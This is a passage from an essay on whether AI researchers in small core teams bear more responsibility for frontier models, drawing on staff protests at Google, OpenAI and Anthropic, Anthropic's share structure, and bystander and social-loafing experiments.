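Far more people heard about Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 than about any of these, but Anthropic still went public ten weeks later. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the amount the company expected to keep from the sale at about $117 billion. It is too early to judge what Coxon changed, since a warning can take years to affect policy. But one person's exit did not visibly stop or delay a model in any of these cases. People who resign seem to gain a public audience but lose whatever influence they had inside the company.

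### Acting together

In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 Manhattan Project colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly announced terms of surrender. General Groves's office held on to the petition, and Truman didn't see it before the bombing.

These 70 people were among the project's best scientists, and they were the kind of small expert group that the argument about small teams describes. But they acted too late. While the bomb was unfinished, a large enough group of physicists could have withheld work that the Army needed. Once the bomb was ready, the Army no longer needed their work, and they could only make requests. Staff at an AI company are in much the same position after a training run, because the company keeps the finished model whether they stay or leave.

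Google's staff objected to Project Maven in 2018, while the company could still withdraw. They had found out that Google was working on the project, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. According to Scientific American, Meredith Whittaker, one of the organisers, put the objections to management at an internal meeting. In June Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons.

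The signatories were less than 5% of Google's roughly 85,000 workers, so they succeeded without being a small team or a majority. But they ended only Google's part in Maven. Other contractors took the project over, and the Pentagon expanded it. In 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its published principles.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Within three days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman was back in charge two days later, with a largely new board.

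The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, and the staff had no formal say, but together the staff could have emptied the company by leaving. No single signature mattered much. Suppose 700 people signed and the board would have given in to 500. Then 200 others would have had to withdraw before any one person's signature decided the result, so each signatory's degree of responsibility is 1/201 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

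The letter was only part of the reason Altman returned. Investors were also pressing for it, and the staff's threat to leave was credible mainly because Microsoft had offered everyone a job. The staff also had money at stake, since the company was about to let them sell shares at a high price. They used their leverage to restore a chief executive after the board responsible for overseeing him had removed him. A group with the power to change a project's course may use it to keep the project going.

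Staff had much less success in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to refuse the same demands. By 27 February more than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed. Anthropic refused the Pentagon, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

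The sixty people were just over 1% of OpenAI's staff, and they hadn't threatened to leave. One executive, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics hardware work, did resign over the agreement in March. The same month, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. In August a federal court ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by labeling it a supply-chain risk, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It is unclear how much the brief helped.

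### Pacing the Frontier

The broadest joint action so far is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that staff of rival companies published on 28 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the number soon reached 1,171. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

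The signatories asked only for the option to slow down later. They explain that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed to help establish common knowledge, meaning everyone knows that the others see the problem too. He also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

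The list includes people with great individual power, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, which probably helped it spread but also means that signing carried little risk and put little pressure on anyone's employer. The signatories did not threaten to withhold their work.

Little seems to have changed inside the companies since. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic, in its October filing to go public, committed to letting outside evaluators work within the company but showed no willingness to control the pace of frontier AI development on its own. METR's assessment that month suggested that progress at the company was speeding up.

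### Who has the votes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the fullest public account of formal power in a frontier company. Anthropic has five classes of shares, and voting rights don't match ownership.

| Class | Holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | Together, 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" |
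| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of most directors |

The founders' single share lets them choose three of the seven directors and win any general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock can't dilute the share's power, and that the share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the founders' company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four directors. The trustees choose their own successors and have no authority over day-to-day management.

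The matters employees can vote on are less clear. Anthropic's cover page refers only to "certain limited matters", and Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) calls them "specified protections". On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The Reuters story in Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes an earlier plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

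So Class E seems to concern who governs the company, and none of these accounts mentions a vote on whether to train or release a model. The power to overrule the trust is probably new for employees. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found nothing in the charter in force before the listing that let other shareholders override the trust. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's rules now allow a milder version of what OpenAI's staff did in 2023, when they sided with a founder against the people overseeing him.

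Employees can use this power only if the founders agree, and each employee also needs the support of thousands of colleagues. Suppose 5,300 employees had one vote each and were equally likely to vote yes or no. One person's vote would then have about a 1% chance of deciding the result. In a vote among the seven founders on the same assumptions, it would have a 31% chance, which is the chance that the other six split three to three. Real votes are seldom so evenly balanced, so both figures would usually be lower.

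Two of the seven people behind the founders' share are also leading researchers, though. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and Chris Olah leads research on how its models work internally. But a central position in the company doesn't guarantee a place among the seven. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the company still considers Mann a co-founder, although he has no part in the founders' vote.

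### Whether fewer people answer for more

Staff's power to change a project's course is a stronger reason than their causal contribution to think that each member of a small team bears more responsibility, because a few people are easier to organise than many. Suppose a project has to stop if half its skilled staff refuse to continue. In a team of 20, a researcher who persuades three friends has four of the ten people she needs, while on a project of 20,000 she has four of 10,000. If she and her colleagues don't try, they have a much better excuse on the larger project, where they could more plausibly say that they could never have organised it.

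Hanford's builders left in large numbers, but they left separately and for their own reasons, and the plant was still built. If the same number had walked out together and persuaded others not to take their jobs, they might have delayed the atomic bomb. They had little chance to plan this because hardly any of them knew what they were building.

The philosopher Virginia Held examined this kind of failure in a 1970 paper, *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* She imagined strangers in a subway carriage who watch one passenger strangle another, even though a few of them together could easily overpower the attacker. She thought we can blame them for not acting if any reasonable person could see what to do. If it wasn't obvious what to do, we may still be able to blame them for not organising themselves to decide.

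AI researchers are much better placed than Held's passengers to act together. They know one another, many have worked at more than one of the companies, and they have had years to talk. Their know-how is also scarce, so a company that could replace any one of its researchers would struggle to replace 200 at once. If four leading companies each have a core team of about 300, those teams have only about 1,200 members in total. Slightly fewer people than that signed Pacing the Frontier, though many of the signatories are surely not on a core team.

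The objection is that other people hold the decisive power. Executives decide whether to train and release a model, directors can replace the executives, and founders and trustees choose the directors. Investors and suppliers have power even without votes. Zinner describes contracts that let suppliers determine when Anthropic can draw some of its financing, though there's no sign that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. The government, above all of them, can forbid a product or stop buying it. On this view the researcher is in Drosihn's position, or at best the packer's, and the people above her should answer for what the company does.

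That is a good reason to hold powerful people more responsible, but it gives little reason to hold researchers less responsible, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. Amodei's power to cancel a training run doesn't reduce what his engineers could do by refusing to start it. People with formal authority can also do little unless others carry out their orders, as OpenAI's board discovered.

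The chief executives and chief scientists who signed Pacing the Frontier, in turn, asked the government to act because they didn't think a single company could do so alone. They may be right. But if staff defer to executives, and executives defer to a government that wants to keep ahead of China, nobody uses the power they have.

A more serious difficulty is that joint leverage depends on what other people are willing to do. Suppose a researcher spends months trying to persuade her colleagues to hold back a dangerous model, and they refuse. It would be unfair to say that she could have stopped it, because she needed their help and had asked for it. Her colleagues don't have that excuse. So when a team could have acted and didn't, its members aren't all equally responsible. But each of them had a reason to raise the matter, and can be blamed if they never did.

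This standard favours the small team, but not because of its size alone. Google's protesters organised thousands of people in a very large company because they had found out about the contract in time and could discuss it openly. A team of twelve that never discusses the purpose of its work has less power to act together in practice than they did. Groves's secrecy therefore limited the bomb workers' power as well as their knowledge.

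Bowls therefore had very little power of either kind. He could have left, but someone else would have taken over his lathe. The core-team researcher usually can't stop a model alone either, unless her job includes approving a training run or a release. In that case, her position is closer to Weinbacher's than to Drosihn's. But she has a real chance of organising colleagues whom the company can't quickly replace, and she knows why doing so might matter.

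Staff may not have this power for long. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a company could carry on without its staff, and their threat to leave would lose most of its force. The people who signed Pacing the Frontier think this may happen soon, which gives them a reason to use their joint leverage while their employers still need them.

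## Why people in groups feel less responsible

A researcher who could organise her colleagues is unlikely to try unless she feels that it is up to her. Felt responsibility is how responsible people believe or sense they are, which may be more or less than they actually are. A mother may feel responsible when a careless driver hits the child she sent to the shop, even if the driver doesn't. So even if philosophers are right that nobody becomes less responsible because others are involved, people may still feel less responsible, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. If small teams prevented this, core-team researchers would be less tempted than the machinist to think that their part didn't count.

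### The seizure on the intercom

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) staged a medical emergency for 72 psychology students in New York. Each student sat alone in a small room and joined what seemed to be a discussion of personal problems over an intercom, but the other voices were recordings. One speaker, who had mentioned that he was prone to seizures, began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't know what the other listeners were doing. An assistant waited in the corridor just outside, and Darley and Latané timed how long each student took to leave the room.

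Among students who thought that nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, about two minutes after the fit began. The figure was 62% among those who thought one other person was listening and 31% among those who thought four others were. (The first and last groups had only 13 students each.)

More listeners didn't necessarily make the victim less likely to get help. If each of five people has a 31% chance of going for help in time, the chance that at least one goes is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, almost the same as for a lone listener. But help would have come later. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, while none of those who thought there were four others had.

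One person can report a seizure, but holding back a model usually takes several people acting together. Suppose three of the five students had needed to act. With a 31% chance of each acting, they would have succeeded 18% of the time. If each had been as likely to act as a lone listener, they would have succeeded 97% of the time. Diffusion of responsibility therefore does the most damage to collective action, which gives core-team researchers most of their power.

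Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Students in the larger groups said they knew others were listening but that this hadn't affected what they did. The results suggest that it had. A researcher who says her colleagues' silence has nothing to do with her own could likewise be sincere but mistaken.

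Darley and Latané inferred the feeling of responsibility from how quickly people acted, though, and did not measure it directly. Some students may have assumed that another listener had already gone for help. The behaviour itself is well established. Barleben and O’Mahony's *Bystander Effect* cites a 1981 review in which about 75% of people helped when alone, compared with fewer than 53% of those in groups.

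### Mice and money

An emergency gives people a couple of minutes to decide, but AI researchers have years. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied a calmer decision. They offered 124 people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse, after showing them a video of mice being gassed. Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight. Each could take €10 or nothing, all eight decided at once, and eight mice would die if even one person took the money. (These were surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise all have died, which the participants learned afterwards.)

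Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. At least one person in every group took it, so all the groups' mice died. Falk and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer, with 39.7% taking the money alone and 58.3% in groups. When they unexpectedly repeated the charity choice, the share who took the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points in groups but hardly at all among people deciding alone, which is discouraging for teams that work together for years.

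People in the groups were much more likely to take the money if they doubted that their own choice would be pivotal. In the charity version, about 42% of people refused the money, so the chance that all seven others in a group would refuse, making the remaining person's choice pivotal, was only about 0.2% (0.417⁷). The participants' average guess was far higher.

Unlike in the intercom experiment, someone who took the money could correctly argue that refusing it would almost certainly have saved nothing. This argument was even stronger in another version of the charity experiment, where people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, 145 of the next 153 people took the money.

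But people can accept this reasoning without believing that it excuses them. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former chief financial officer of the energy company Enron, who went to prison for helping to hide its losses. He said that Enron would have found another chief financial officer if he had refused, but he compared that excuse to defending a murder by saying someone else would have committed it. In the mouse experiment, 17.9% of the people who thought there was no chance that their choice would change the outcome still refused the money.

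### From two people to thousands

People also put less effort into a task when they think others are sharing it, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), Latané, Williams and Harkins asked 36 students to shout as loudly as they could. The students wore blindfolds, and headphones that played a recording of people shouting, so the experimenters could make a student believe he was shouting with others when he was alone. Students produced 82% of their usual sound when they thought they had one partner and 74% when they thought they had five.

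*Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives* (Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco, 2002) has the most direct measurement of felt responsibility. The researchers gave 122 students what they said was an intelligence test, in groups of two, four, six or eight. They then told each group that it had done very well or badly, regardless of its answers. Each student divided 100 points of responsibility for the result among the group's members.

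| People in the group, counting the participant | Went for help before the victim's voice cut out | Strength of shouting | Took the money and let mice die | Own share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 100% | 46% | – |
| 2 | 62% | 82% | – | 52% |
| 4 | – | – | – | 28% |
| 5 | 31% | – | – | – |
| 6 | – | 74% | – | 18% |
| 8 | – | – | 59% | 13% |

The last column is weaker support for dilution than it looks, because the students had to divide 100 points among the members of their group. The average share must then fall as the group grows, and an equal division would give 50%, 25%, 17% and 12.5%. The students also rated how much each member had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 5 with no fixed total. Their average rating of themselves was 4.4 in pairs and 3.6 in groups of eight. So people in groups of eight claimed a quarter as much responsibility as people in pairs when they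 had to divide a fixed total, but rated their own contribution only about a fifth lower.

In all these experiments, the effect is already clear in groups of two to eight. In the intercom experiment, almost half of the fall in helping came with the change from one listener to two. In an earlier rope-pulling experiment that Latané and colleagues describe, people pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they thought they had one partner, and at 85% when they thought they had two to six.

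For the mouse experiment, Falk and colleagues calculated how many people would take the money if they kept deciding until their guesses about each other were accurate. In groups of three, the share could settle as low as 14%, but also at 66% or 86%. In groups of eight, almost everyone would take the money except those who refuse on principle. A team of three may therefore give its members some protection against feeling that their choices don't matter, but a core team of 300 is far larger.

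Comparing a team of 300 with a workforce of 5,000 is partly guesswork, because none of these experiments used groups of thousands. If each person felt an equal share of the responsibility, that share would drop by 87.5 percentage points between working alone and working in a group of eight, but by only 0.3 points between a team of 300 and one of 5,000. A curve that Latané and colleagues fitted to the shouting results suggests a larger difference between the two teams. Extended to those sizes, it predicts effort at roughly 45% of the solo level in the team of 300 and 30% in the team of 5,000. But they fitted it to groups of one, two and six, so it is a poor guide to groups of thousands.

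Economists have tested larger groups in games where each player can keep some money or put it towards something that benefits everyone. *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision* describes one such experiment with 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100. The larger groups did slightly better, and a tenfold increase in size raised efficiency by 10%. Cuesta, Hernández and Sánchez ran games with up to 1,000 players and found that the players behaved much like those in small groups. These games measure cooperation rather than how responsible people feel, but they show no sign of a sharp change between a hundred and a thousand people.

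So whether an organisation has hundreds or thousands of people probably matters little to how responsible they feel. The number of people someone works beside each day may matter more. Bowls shared a workshop with a few other machinists, and a core-team researcher may share her experiments with about as many colleagues, whatever the size of either organisation.

### When people in groups do feel responsible

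Working in a group doesn't always weaken people's sense of responsibility. Latané and colleagues suspected that people loafed partly because nobody could tell how loudly each person had shouted. To test this in 1981, they told people that the equipment could measure each person's shouting even in a group, and the loafing disappeared. When Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies of loafing in 1993, they found a moderate average effect of about 0.44 standard deviations. The effect was weaker when someone could evaluate each person's work and when people found the task meaningful. Both are often true of research at a frontier company, where colleagues know whose idea sped up training.

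People in groups are also more likely to help when they know each other or the danger is greater. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) reviewed the research on emergencies in *The Bystander-Effect* and found a weaker bystander effect when the bystanders weren't strangers. In an earlier experiment by Fischer's group, described in *The Psychologist*, people saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of people who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutal, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with company went to help. If a danger from AI looked that obvious, researchers might act as readily together as alone. But most warnings about AI are less clear than an attack, and colleagues disagree about what they mean.

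A person's role also affects how responsible they feel. When Forsyth and colleagues told groups they had failed, people who saw themselves as the leader took 42% of the responsibility on average, and the others took 24%. Nobody in a group of eight called themselves the leader. Forsyth and colleagues also describe an experiment in which boys built domino designs in groups of three. The boys all did much the same work, but the one who placed the first domino felt more responsible for how the group did. In another experiment, people who thought they had an important task felt more responsible and got more done. Someone whose employer keeps telling her that her skills are rare may well feel more responsible too.

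These findings are the best reason to expect more felt responsibility in a core team than in a wartime factory. But most of them concern how responsible people feel for their own work or their group's performance, not for what happens later. Bowls may have felt fully responsible for every slug without feeling responsible for the bomb. A researcher can also take pride in a training method and consider the model's release someone else's responsibility.

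### How AI developers see their own part

For her doctorate, Tricia Griffin interviewed more than 40 senior AI developers. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she says the developers know they are making ethical choices but tend to compartmentalise. Many felt they lacked the tools or the support from colleagues to choose well. One had to balance fairness against safety and aimed for a compromise without understanding what the trade-off would mean.

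Griffin thinks companies benefit from treating developers as replaceable, because developers who see themselves that way ask fewer awkward questions. They needn't take themselves seriously as moral agents because nobody asks them to explain their choices, and having built only a small piece of a system makes it easier to go along. She would leave legal responsibility with companies or their chief executives but expect developers to account for what they personally decided. She says that after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm wrongly marked families as likely fraudsters, people never considered including the algorithm's developers in the discussion.

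David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus heard something similar in interviews with 27 AI engineers, published in 2023. Many of the engineers didn't think the questions in ethical guidelines were theirs to answer. Some thought they lacked the power or ability to deal with them. Their teams could be small, but they still saw themselves as one link in a long supply chain.

Neither project was limited to people who build frontier models, and nobody seems to have published a survey of how responsible those people feel. Coxon and the colleagues who backed him in public clearly took the question personally, but they may be unusual, since people who feel no responsibility have little reason to post about it.

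Laboratory experiments can't fill the gap, because their participants were mostly students with no shared history and little to lose. An AI researcher has a career, friends at work and perhaps shares worth millions, all of which give her a strong motive to believe that her part is small. Falk and colleagues tested for this kind of self-deception by asking 87 outsiders, who didn't stand to gain the €10 that participants could take, to guess how often someone in a group would be pivotal. The outsiders' guesses were much the same as the participants', so the participants don't seem to have distorted their beliefs to justify taking the money, but people might do so for a much larger sum.

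A sincere feeling that one's part is negligible is poor evidence that it is. Students who thought four others were also listening to the seizure were less likely to fetch help, although each of them could still have done so by walking a few steps down the corridor.
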